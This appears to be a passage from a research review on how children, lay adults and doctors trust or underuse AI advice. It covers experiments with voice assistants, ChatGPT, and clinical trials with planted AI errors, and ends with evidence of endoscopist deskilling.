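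Each child joined a video call and chose whichever voice assistant they knew most about from Alexa, Siri and Google Home. For each of five science topics, the experimenter asked whether the child would rather put the question to the assistant or to "a child like you", and then read out an explanation from each. One explanation was circular, meaning that it mostly repeated the question, such as "It rains because water falls from the sky and gets us wet." The other gave a reason, such as that the clouds fill with water and get too heavy. The better explanations always came from the assistant for half of the children and from the peer for the other half.

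In this first experiment, significantly more than half of the 143 children chose to ask the assistant and preferred its explanations, and the quality of the explanations made little difference. Children tended to rate the assistant as good at explaining even when all its explanations were circular. Their ratings of the peer were evenly split even when the peer gave the better explanations.

A child can sensibly think that Alexa knows more about aeroplanes than another child does, so the second experiment replaced the peer with a teacher and tested 167 new children. The children still preferred the assistant overall, but this time, across the five topics, they were more likely to side with either source if it had given the better explanations. When asked at the end who was better at answering science questions, children favoured the assistant if it had given the better explanations, but were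 evenly split if the teacher had. Haber and colleagues conclude that children seem to ignore the quality of a voice assistant's explanations, which describes their first experiment better than their second.

The design also favoured the assistant, because it was a familiar product that the child had picked herself, while the teacher was a generic picture. A child might have chosen differently if the picture had shown her own teacher.

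The experiments also did not test whether children believe false claims. Circular explanations are weak but usually true, and one of those used was not very circular. It was that planes fly because they go fast enough to stay in the air, which is part of the real reason. The experimenter also asked, "Do you like what [Alexa/Siri/Google] or the child said?", so a four-year-old might choose Alexa's answer because she likes Alexa. Some of the reasons children gave had little to do with the explanations, such as one child's comment that the assistant was "more smarter than five billion teachers".

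An earlier experiment tested separately which source children chose and whose information they accepted. Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Children prefer to learn from smart devices*, asked 30 children aged five and six whether they wanted to learn about obscure animals from an Amazon Echo or from a person. The children chose the Echo more often, but they did not accept its information more often than the person's. With only 30 children, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, but it is a good reason not to treat a preference for asking Alexa as proof that children believe whatever it tells them.

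### A partner that turns wrong

The strongest evidence that children can be wary of machines comes from a guessing game in which they learned of each error straight away. Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, tested 168 children aged four to seven and then 168 adults. In each of eight rounds, the player saw an unfamiliar object and three possible names for it. A partner, either a woman called Anne or the robot Nao, suggested a name before the player chose one. A bell or a buzzer then sounded, and the player learned who had been right.

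The partner's lines were all on video. It was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After each error, some partners admitted the mistake, some also apologised, and some gloated ("haha I told you the wrong one"). With two kinds of partner (human and robot) and three reactions, there were six groups of 28 children and six of 28 adults. The table gives the range across the groups, except in round 1, where it gives one average for human partners and one for robot partners. A player who ignored the partner and guessed would choose the suggested name a third of the time.

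| Round | The partner's record so far | Children who followed it | Adults who followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 61–62% | 80–82% |
| 6 | 4 right, 1 wrong | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| 7 | 4 right, 2 wrong | 7–43% | 39–64% |
| 8 | 4 right, 3 wrong | 11–25% | 32–46% |

Most children and adults followed their partner, a stranger, in round 1, and most forgave a single error. After the second error, trust fell sharply. Flanagan and colleagues found that between rounds 1–5 and rounds 6–8, the rate at which players followed their partner fell by 33 percentage points among adults and by 45 among six- and seven-year-olds. The four- and five-year-olds did not differ reliably from either group. The analysis was exploratory and the gap between adults and school-age children was modest, at about a third of a standard deviation, but most people would expect trust to fall further among adults.

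The older children followed both kinds of partner, not just robots, less than younger children did. This was true even in the early rounds, when the partner was always right, so some of their scepticism was underreliance.

The adults' behaviour is also more defensible than it looks. Before round 8, the partner had been right in four rounds out of seven, or 57%. If its next suggestion had the same chance of being right, each of the other two names had a chance of about 21%, so the best choice was to follow the partner again. Children who had stopped following it were treating its recent errors as a sign that it had changed, which was correct in this game. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that adults change their minds more slowly because they know from experience that people are rarely always right or always wrong.

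This defence fails for the groups whose partner gloated. By round 7, these players had twice heard the partner announce that it had misled them, so its good record in the early rounds no longer mattered. Adults with gloating partners generally recognised the malicious intent, yet 15 of the 28 adults with the gloating human followed her suggestion in that round, compared with only 2 of the 28 children. The difference may be partly because the adults took part alone and online, while an experimenter talked each child through the game.

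The older children were wary, except of the robot that apologised. Their odds of following it after an error were about three times their odds of following a human who apologised in the same words, though the estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 10.2). Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children of this age may hear a person's apology as mere politeness but a robot's as sincere, perhaps as a promise to do better. In the game, the robot apologised and then gave another wrong answer. Chatbots also apologise readily when a user corrects them, and a child who hears the apology as a promise has a poor reason to trust the next answer.

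### Does trust in machines grow with age?

Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman, who have studied thousands of children, report in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026) that by the age of seven, children often prefer technological sources to teachers, peers and other adults for factual information. This includes information about science, current events and even the future. Smart speakers can look up science and current events but not the future, which suggests that children misunderstand what information these devices can provide.

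*3- to 6-Year-Old Children's Epistemic Trust in Intelligent Voice Assistants* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a Chinese study, found that both children and adults trusted voice assistants more than human informants. Trust in the assistants was higher among six-year-olds than among four- and five-year-olds, and higher still among adults.

This need not contradict Flanagan and colleagues, because the two experiments measured different things. The Chinese participants chose between a machine and a person, so their choices show which source they trusted more. In the word game, each player had only one partner, and the results show how much players trusted a partner in general. A six-year-old can become harder to convince in general and still increasingly favour machines over people when she has to choose.

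In the second experiment by Haber and colleagues, six-year-olds leaned towards the teacher more than four-year-olds did, which is harder to reconcile with a preference for machines that rises steadily with age. School may explain the difference, since American four-year-olds have not yet started kindergarten and many six-year-olds spend every weekday with a teacher who answers their questions. If so, children's preference for machines depends on who the alternative is as well as on their age.

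### ChatGPT or a parent

Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and colleagues at Uppsala University in Sweden had children choose between a parent and ChatGPT in a study published in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in September 2026. The details come from SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026).

Seventy children, half aged six and half aged eight, took part in the experiment in 2025. Each child could reach a parent in a nearby room through a smartphone, and ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode through an iPad. The child first chatted with ChatGPT for about five minutes and watched a short demonstration. The researchers had given ChatGPT the child's name and interests, and had instructed it to suit its answers to the child's age and not to ask follow-up questions. They then gave the child 21 questions, and for each one the child chose whether the parent or ChatGPT would answer. Seven questions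 were factual, such as how far away the moon is. Seven were about the child's own life, such as the child's first word. The other seven were about interpreting other people, such as why somebody might often stare at you in silence.

The researchers scored each child's choices on each type of question from −7 (always the parent) to +7 (always the AI). The average scores can be converted into numbers of questions.

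| Type of question | Six-year-olds chose the AI | Eight-year-olds chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 4.6 of 7 | 4.5 of 7 |
| Interpreting other people | 4.9 of 7 | 4.9 of 7 |
| The child's own life | 2.2 of 7 | 1.4 of 7 |

The children preferred the AI for facts, but they still took about a third of the factual questions to their parents. They clearly preferred their parents for questions about their own lives. One child explained, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me."

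More surprisingly, they chose the AI for questions about other people as often as for factual questions. The researchers had predicted the results for factual and personal questions, but not for questions about other people. Li and colleagues had found that children and adults were more inclined to ask voice assistants about nature than about social matters, though their social questions may have differed from those in the Swedish study. ChatGPT also converses much more naturally than older voice assistants, which might make it seem better informed about people.

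It is hard to say whether the children trusted ChatGPT too much on these questions, because nobody can look up the right interpretation of a classmate's silence, so there is no accuracy rate to compare their trust with. A parent has a clear advantage, though, because she may know who the classmate is and what happened last week. ChatGPT was instructed not to ask follow-up questions, so it couldn't ask about this. Astor and colleagues also raise a concern that applies even if the AI makes no errors. Children learn many of their ideas about thoughts and feelings from the words others use to explain them, so an AI they often consult could influence how they think about other people.

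Several features of the experiment could have inflated the preference for AI. The children had just spent time with ChatGPT but no comparable time with their parents, and talking to it may have been a novelty. The families came from one Swedish university city, and the researchers tested the two age groups at different times, which makes the differences between the groups less certain. The researchers also did not ask the children why they chose as they did. A child who already knew how her mother would answer may have picked the iPad out of curiosity.

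### Knowing that AI makes mistakes

When asked whether ChatGPT could make mistakes, 82% of the children in Uppsala said yes. Among the eight-year-olds the figure was 94%, which implies about 70% among the six-year-olds. But 51% of all the children said that the AI knew the most about things, while 26% said that it and their parents knew the same amount and 23% said that their parents knew the most. Only one of the 35 eight-year-olds thought that a parent knew more.

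Astor and colleagues call it a "developmental paradox" that the older children trusted the AI more relative to their parents, although more of them knew it could err. This is less paradoxical given that parents also err. Suppose a girl thinks ChatGPT is wrong about one factual question in ten and her father about three in ten. She is right to ask ChatGPT, even though she knows it makes mistakes. Her estimates may be roughly accurate for questions like the distance to the moon. Preferring AI to a parent is therefore not overtrust in itself, but it becomes overtrust if she underestimates how often ChatGPT is wrong, or expects it to be as reliable as it is on astronomy in subjects where its record is worse.

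Knowing that AI can be wrong also doesn't help a child recognise a wrong answer. One six-year-old said, "Everyone can make mistakes," a general statement that gives no reason to doubt any particular answer. Another said, "Yes, he just lied," which doubts one answer but treats the error as deliberate, and a child who expects only lies may not look for honest mistakes.

The researchers planted no errors and recorded only whom the children asked, so the children never had to decide whether to believe a false answer. Haber and colleagues recorded which explanations children liked, but none was plainly false. Flanagan and colleagues used false answers, but their robot was not a chatbot, and it revealed each mistake as soon as the child had answered. We therefore know a good deal about whom children like to ask and how they respond to errors they discover, but very little about how often they believe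 a chatbot's errors when they don't discover them.

### Children as chatbot designers

Older children can also show what they mean by trust when they build their own chatbots. For *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues ran workshops in which 115 students made 119 chatbots, using a choice of existing language models. The youngest students, in second and third grade, turned toys into talking characters. The evidence about trust comes mainly from 24 students aged 10 to 13 and 15 students aged 14 to 18, who wrote rules for their chatbots and set how confident, open about its limits, formal and assertive each should be.

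Each setting ranged from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The confidence setting averaged 2.62 among the 10- to 13-year-olds and 2.29 among the older students. Openness about limits averaged 2.28 among the younger students and 2.59 among the older ones. Younger students seem to have thought a trustworthy chatbot should sound certain, while older students more often wanted it to admit what it didn't know. In surveys after the workshop, both groups reported knowing more about hallucinations than before, yet the younger students still made their chatbots sound very sure.

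Some students judged trustworthiness separately from accuracy. Of the 34 hobby chatbots that the 10- to 13-year-olds made, five had instructions to give wrong answers and another five to give nonsense. One student, who had made a chatbot that gave wrong answers and another for science, called both "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do". This is a reasonable use of the word, since we also trust an actor to play a liar. But it is risky if students apply it to commercial chatbots, because the companies that make them decide what they are meant to do.

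Another student turned confidence and assertiveness "way up" on a chatbot meant to be wrong. On one meant to be right, the student left confidence at medium so that users could correct it. The student understood that a chatbot can sound sure without being right, which many of the adults in earlier experiments overlooked.

Ozturk and colleagues conclude that the younger students' trust exceeded the measured quality of their chatbots, while the older students' trust matched it more closely. An AI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, scored the chatbots' replies from 1 to 4 for how well they answered the message and how well they matched the purpose, rules and personality the student had chosen. The younger students' chatbots averaged 2.75 and the older students' averaged 3.10. These scores measure whether a chatbot followed its design, not whether its answers were true, so a chatbot designed to give wrong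 answers could score highly. The difference came mainly from the younger students' hobby chatbots, which averaged 2.56. Their academic chatbots averaged 3.01 and did not differ reliably from those of the older students.

Age may not explain the difference in trust. The younger students attended a two-day summer camp in person, while the older ones took an online course over six weeks, which gave them more time to notice problems. Ozturk and colleagues treat the age comparison as exploratory.

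The workshop also planted errors in a way that could have taught students that a well-written rule makes a chatbot accurate, which is only partly true of chatbots elsewhere. If a student's instructions were vague or contradictory, the software secretly rewrote the chatbot's replies to make them false, and it stopped once the instructions improved. One student, troubled by hallucinations, added a rule that the chatbot should always double-check its information, and reported that this "helped a lot" and that the phrase "double check the information" now appeared in the chatbot's reasoning. But a model can repeat an instruction without following it. If the errors did become rarer, it may have been because the more specific rules had switched off the planted ones.

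### How children differ from adults

Children usually know less about how these systems work, though they do test them. MIT Technology Review's *Why kids don't trust Alexa* describes how the psychologist Judith Danovitch overheard her four-year-old son asking Siri what colour shirt he was wearing. She finds that children of about that age commonly test what a voice assistant knows in this way. But Girouard and Gelman report that children have limited knowledge of such devices and often blame users for what goes wrong. Asked about a stranger viewing photos that someone had stored online, one child reasoned, "Well if they put it there then they know". A child who thinks this way might blame a chatbot's wrong answer on her own question.

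Younger children are also more inclined to see machines as having minds, but this doesn't seem to be why they trust them. In the word game, younger children more often said that the robot had feelings and could think for itself. Those beliefs did not predict how much children followed the robot, whereas believing that it knew the answers to a lot of questions did. Among adults, seeing the robot as more human went with less trust. Similarly, in the earlier experiment, a video presenting LLMs as companions changed adults' beliefs about the LLMs' minds but not how often adults adopted their answers. Correcting a child's ideas about what a chatbot knows may therefore do more good than persuading the child that it has no feelings.

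Children are also less able than adults to check an answer. A four-year-old can't read a second source, and a voice assistant's spoken reply has no links to open. Adults have these options, though many in the earlier experiments didn't use them. A young child's best check is to ask someone else, and she may well do so. Haber and colleagues cite research finding that preschoolers ask more than 76 questions an hour and persist when an answer doesn't satisfy them. The Uppsala experiment allowed only one source per question, so children couldn't check answers this way. At home, a child can ask ChatGPT why a friend has stopped talking to her and then ask her mother, who may disagree.

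Children are, if anything, more willing than adults to change their minds after errors. Six- and seven-year-olds gave up on a failing partner sooner than adults did, and even preschoolers in Singapore distinguished accurate from inaccurate informants. In both experiments, however, the children could tell when the informant was wrong, either because they already knew the word or because a buzzer sounded. Children who ask a chatbot about something new usually find out that an answer is wrong only if an adult who knows the right one is listening.

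## Randomised trials and reader studies with doctors

Trials show that doctors catch some errors in AI advice but follow many others, and that they leave a good deal of correct advice unused. Doctors should still be harder to mislead about medicine than the children and lay adults in the earlier experiments, because they know enough to judge an answer. Hospitals that use LLMs rely on doctors to check the output before it affects a patient.

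### Mammograms with false suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They gave each image a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide on the next step but is not itself a diagnosis. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

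The system's first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists can often tell whether a suggested category fits, so the first ten cases gave them reason to think the system was competent before it made a mistake. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an adviser with a perfect record was likewise more persuasive when participants knew about that record. The initial run of correct suggestions is fairly realistic, because a hospital would be unlikely to keep a system that failed on its first day, but the 30% error rate afterwards is less realistic.

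| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare images with right and wrong AI suggestions, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without AI. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the images correctly without AI, for example, the right suggestions added 20 points and the wrong ones took away 40. The 60-point difference therefore overstates the harm done by the wrong suggestions, unless the right ones didn't help.

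### Does experience protect doctors?

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience helped only when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most easily drawn towards a category that was too high. The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but even they got more than half of the images with a wrong suggestion wrong. That group had only five radiologists, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

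In a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers also assessed the scans without AI. On scans where the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. This is better evidence that experience protects against being misled by AI, because it compares the same readers with and without the false alarm, though there were only 30 readings per group.

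Doctors who read an image correctly may still follow a wrong AI estimate. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw wrong risk estimates from an LLM. In 19.4% of the cases they had put in the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate. An experiment that recorded only the category would not have detected these changes.

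Experience may also help less when doctors see the AI's answer before they have formed a view. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which doctors, like lay people, deferred more when the AI's recommendation came first, and deferred particularly strongly when an LLM wrote the explanation. The researchers had not expected such a clear pattern in experienced clinicians.

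### Trained doctors and planted errors

Twenty hours of training in AI did not prevent overreliance in a trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, April 2026). The 44 doctors had learned what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Between June and August 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using their usual resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

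Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps, so the scores reflect more than the share of patients diagnosed correctly. Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those given some flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other.

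The average understates the effect of a single error, because half of the flawed group's recommendations were sound. If the sound ones helped as much as they did in the other group, the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, at about 28 points each. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the errors affected only those participants, their loss was about 40 points per flawed case.

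The trial shows that doctors with this much training still follow wrong advice often enough to lower their scores, even when looking at it is optional. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether an assistant that is wrong half the time is worse than none.

### Correct advice that doctors don't use

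The best-known sign of the opposite problem comes from an American trial at the end of 2023, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). The trial gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use only conventional resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, while the other half could also use GPT-4. The researchers planted no errors.

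Doctors filled in a grid for each case. They could name three diagnoses, and each earned up to one point if it was plausible. For each diagnosis, they earned up to two points for the findings that supported it and up to two for those that opposed it. The final diagnosis earned two points if it was the best one and one if it was plausible or too vague. Suggested next steps also earned points. The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 themselves, its median score was 92%.

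Underreliance probably explains some of the gap between GPT-4 alone and the doctors who used it, but the trial doesn't show how much. GPT-4 alone had the full case and a prompt that the researchers had refined over several attempts, while the doctors wrote their own questions and may have received poorer answers. As in the Oxford trial with the public, the system was tested alone under somewhat different conditions from those in which people used it. The grid also gives credit for thoroughness, and a doctor with ten minutes per case is likely to list fewer opposing findings than a program that writes them out in seconds.

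*Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk in which Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. An AI model was more accurate than 78% of them on one measure, but showing them its results did not improve their performance on average. Rajpurkar's team attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the AI's assessment too little weight.

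*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both overreliance and underreliance. The researchers asked each of 46 doctors 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. The doctors answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system built on the model Llama-4 Scout that also displays passages from textbooks and guidelines. CORA's errors were ones it made itself, not ones the researchers planted. The doctors judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

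The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor was initially wrong and CORA was right, the doctor adopted CORA's answer in 110 of 171 cases. When the doctor was initially right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer in 31 of 48. The failure rates were almost the same, at about 36% and 35%. But the first situation was much more common, so doctors missed 61 correct answers by trusting CORA too little and gave up 17 by trusting it too much.

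The displayed passages seem to have made doctors more likely to accept CORA's answers, whether right or wrong. Doctors adopted right answers 77% of the time when they thought at least one passage supported the answer, and 34% of the time when they thought none did. They resisted wrong answers 92% of the time when they saw no support in the passages, but only 35% of the time when they saw some. The 35% figure comes from 23 decisions, and the researchers did not vary the passages at random. Doctors also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have rated its sources more generously.

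### Using advice without following it

Doctors can also improve on poor advice, which counting accepted and rejected recommendations would not show. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care doctors difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors decided on fluids and on drugs that raise blood pressure. The advice came from a non-LLM model that compared each patient with similar past patients and recommended the treatment with the lowest estimated risk of death. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

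The model had looked good in a test on the records of 6,928 patients, but it did poorly on these cases, even with no planted errors. Doctors who always followed its single recommendation would have chosen one of the best treatments only 31.8% of the time. Doctors who saw the recommendation chose one of the best treatments 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for doctors without advice, though this difference could be due to chance.

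Doctors picked the exact treatment the model recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% when they worked alone. This increase was not reliably smaller when the advice was poor, which looks like automation bias. But doctors given poor advice also tended to choose a treatment one step away from it, such as the recommended amount of fluid with a different decision about drugs. These adjusted plans were among the best far more often than plans further from the advice. One doctor wrote that it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

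Another group of doctors saw only treatments to avoid. The researchers had expected this to leave doctors freer to think. These doctors chose the best treatments 42.9% of the time. When the model wrongly warned against good treatments, the share of doctors who chose them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Warnings can therefore mislead doctors, just as recommendations can, and may be harder to improve on because they don't give the doctor a proposed treatment to adjust.

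### Do newer models and training help?

Some later trials found clearer benefits than the trial by Goh and colleagues. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. This is consistent with the earlier trial, which had a confidence interval that ran up to 8 points and was too small to rule out a benefit of this size.

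The largest benefit was in a trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025. After training in the use of LLMs, 58 doctors completed a similar test. Those with access to an LLM averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with conventional resources. The paper presents the result as evidence of a critical need for AI education, but both groups had received the training, so the trial measured the benefit of access. The low score without AI may better explain the large benefit. Doctors in the American trial scored 74% without AI and had less room to improve, although the two trials may not be directly comparable.

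The LLM alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 70 clinicians that tested AI as a first and as a second opinion. Both arrangements beat conventional resources, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that working together was not automatically better than the AI alone. Doctors who use AI therefore still seem to be less accurate than they could be.

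The gap may matter more as models improve. In a 2026 study in *Science*, summarised by epocrates, an LLM given the text of 76 emergency department cases made a correct or nearly correct diagnosis at first assessment in 67.1% of them, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for doctors. Doctors who reject a model's advice too readily will make more avoidable errors if the model is right more often when they disagree.

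In his October 2026 review of the field, *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez concluded that AI had helped doctors with well-defined detection tasks but not with open-ended diagnosis. His conclusion about diagnosis relied on the trial by Goh and colleagues alone, and it looks too pessimistic given the later results. His judgement that the evidence of harm comes from "single or design-limited studies" is fairer.

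A test of training would need to compare trained and untrained doctors who received the same wrong advice, and no trial described here did this. Comparing doctors by their familiarity with the tool is no substitute. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors who used ChatGPT more than once a month gained an estimated 5 points from access (interval −7 to 16), while those who used it less gained nothing. Qazi's team has since tested whether a behavioural nudge reduces overreliance among trained doctors.

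### How far the results carry over

As in the puzzle experiments, planted errors show more about the harm from a wrong recommendation than about the harm from using a particular model. If each wrong recommendation lowers the score for that case by 28 points, as estimated from the trial by Qazi and colleagues, a model that is wrong in one case out of 20 would lower the average score by only 1.4 points compared with a perfect model, or somewhat more if doctors caught fewer of its errors than of the planted ones.

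All the harm in that trial also came from three flawed recommendations per doctor. With so few, one unusually convincing error can change the result a lot, and adding more doctors would not fix this. A trial needs many different errors, preferably ones the model made itself, before its average result can be generalised to other errors.

It isn't obvious whether overreliance would be more or less common in a real consultation than in a study that uses written cases. Written cases are easier in some ways, because somebody has already collected the relevant facts, which is much of the work in a clinic, and no other patients are waiting. They are harder in that the doctor can't examine the patient or ask another question to test a suspicious suggestion. Participants may also check less carefully than they would at work, because a mistake won't harm anyone.

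### An assistant that listens to the consultation

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, came closer to practice by having doctors obtain the facts themselves. In spring 2025, 13 family doctors from Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o. In about half of the consultations, an assistant running on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

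The assistant also produced suggestions in the other consultations, but the doctors couldn't see them. This gives a rare measure of how often doctors would have reached the same diagnosis anyway. The table shows how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's suggestion.

| Assistant's suggestion | Doctor saw it | Doctor did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 73 of 89 consultations (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
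| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

When the assistant was wrong, doctors made the same error 40% of the time without seeing its suggestion, presumably because the cases misled both doctors and software. Seeing the suggestions raised agreement with the assistant by about 17 percentage points when it was wrong and 18 when it was right, so the doctors seem to have moved towards its answers with little regard to whether they were correct. The increase for wrong suggestions was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval for the adjusted figure −2.7 to 36.8), so this suggests overreliance but does not prove it.

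Overall, the assistant probably helped. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the adjusted share of consultations with at least one correct diagnosis rose from 62.3% without the assistant to 74.6% with it. But doctors could easily add the assistant's suggestion to a list of three without dropping their own, and the improvement in the first diagnosis alone was smaller and inconclusive. The unassisted doctors also had no reference material, which most doctors would have at work.

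The benefit was largest on the hardest cases and among the doctors who had done worst without help, while the assistant seemed to lower accuracy on the easiest cases. Some of this pattern is to be expected because the researchers called a case hard if unassisted doctors had done badly on it. When bad luck contributed to those results, any second group would look better, with or without the assistant. Still, it is plausible that an assistant adds little on easy cases and distracts the doctor.

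### A chatbot that prepares the consultation

The largest of these trials, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to use or not use a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist. PreA ran on a small OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-4.0 mini. It spent about three and a half minutes asking patients about their symptoms, then wrote a report with a medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The 111 specialists took about 15 seconds to read each report. Their consultations averaged 3.14 minutes with patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes with patients who had not used it.

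Tao and colleagues checked whether consultations were shorter because the doctors were copying the chatbot's conclusions. A classification program was hardly better than guessing at telling the doctors' notes on PreA patients from their notes on other patients. The two sets of notes also did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption" of text written by an LLM.

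There is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the reports wholesale, but the trial made copying difficult. The researchers had the specialists read each report on the patient's phone to prevent them from copying it directly into the notes. Doctors might behave differently in a hospital that put the report into the electronic record, next to an empty box for the diagnosis.

The similarity of the notes also doesn't show that the doctors ignored PreA's diagnoses. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found PreA useful for their decisions, and 63 of those valued its preliminary diagnoses. If PreA usually suggested the diagnosis a doctor would have reached anyway, the notes would look much the same whether or not the doctor relied on it. Its diagnoses agreed with the doctors' notes in two thirds of the cases reviewed and disagreed in at most about 6%. In most of the rest, the doctor had left the diagnosis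 blank.

Such high agreement could mean that PreA was accurate, that doctors deferred to it, or both. The Madrid simulation could partly separate these possibilities because its assistant also produced suggestions that doctors never saw. In the Chinese trial, patients in the comparison group did not talk to PreA, so there were no hidden reports to compare with their doctors' notes. If those patients had also used PreA, but their doctors had not seen its reports, the trial would have shown how often reading a report led doctors to PreA's wrong diagnoses.

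## Evidence from professional practice: clinics, courts and offices

Most trials with doctors last for hours, which is too short to show how their judgement changes with daily use of AI. Evidence about daily use comes mainly from clinic records, court decisions, interviews and surveys. These sources describe errors that occurred naturally and had real consequences. But they rarely include a good comparison group, so it is hard to tell what the same people would have done without AI.

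### Colonoscopies on days without AI

The best-known study of this kind concerns an AI detector that analyses the camera's video during a colonoscopy and marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. Four Polish clinics introduced one at the end of 2021 as part of a trial, and switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the detector's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

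Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If adenomas were equally common in both groups, the doctors were missing about a fifth of the patients they would previously have identified.

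This looks like deskilling, the loss of ability that comes from leaving a task to a machine. But the clinics also became much busier. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left more room for patients on the waiting list, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Doctors in a hurry find fewer polyps, and the records don't include how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel.

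The patients changed too, although their age and sex probably explain little of the drop. The median age fell from 62 to 59, and patients over 60 were more than twice as likely as younger ones to have a detected adenoma. If the share of older patients fell by five percentage points, the detection rate would fall by about one point. The share of men rose by seven points, which would raise the detection rate by about half a point. Other differences are harder to rule out because the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients. Sánchez also suggests the season and longer-term trends as possible explanations.

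Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, also below the original 28.4%, though this difference could be due to chance. Busier clinics or healthier patients would have lowered detection both with and without AI. Deskilling could have done the same if the detector only partly made up for the doctors' lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues favour deskilling as the explanation, and suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because their doctors had become worse at working without it. Data from similar clinics that did not introduce AI would help to decide between these explanations. If their detection rates also fell that winter, AI was probably not the main cause.

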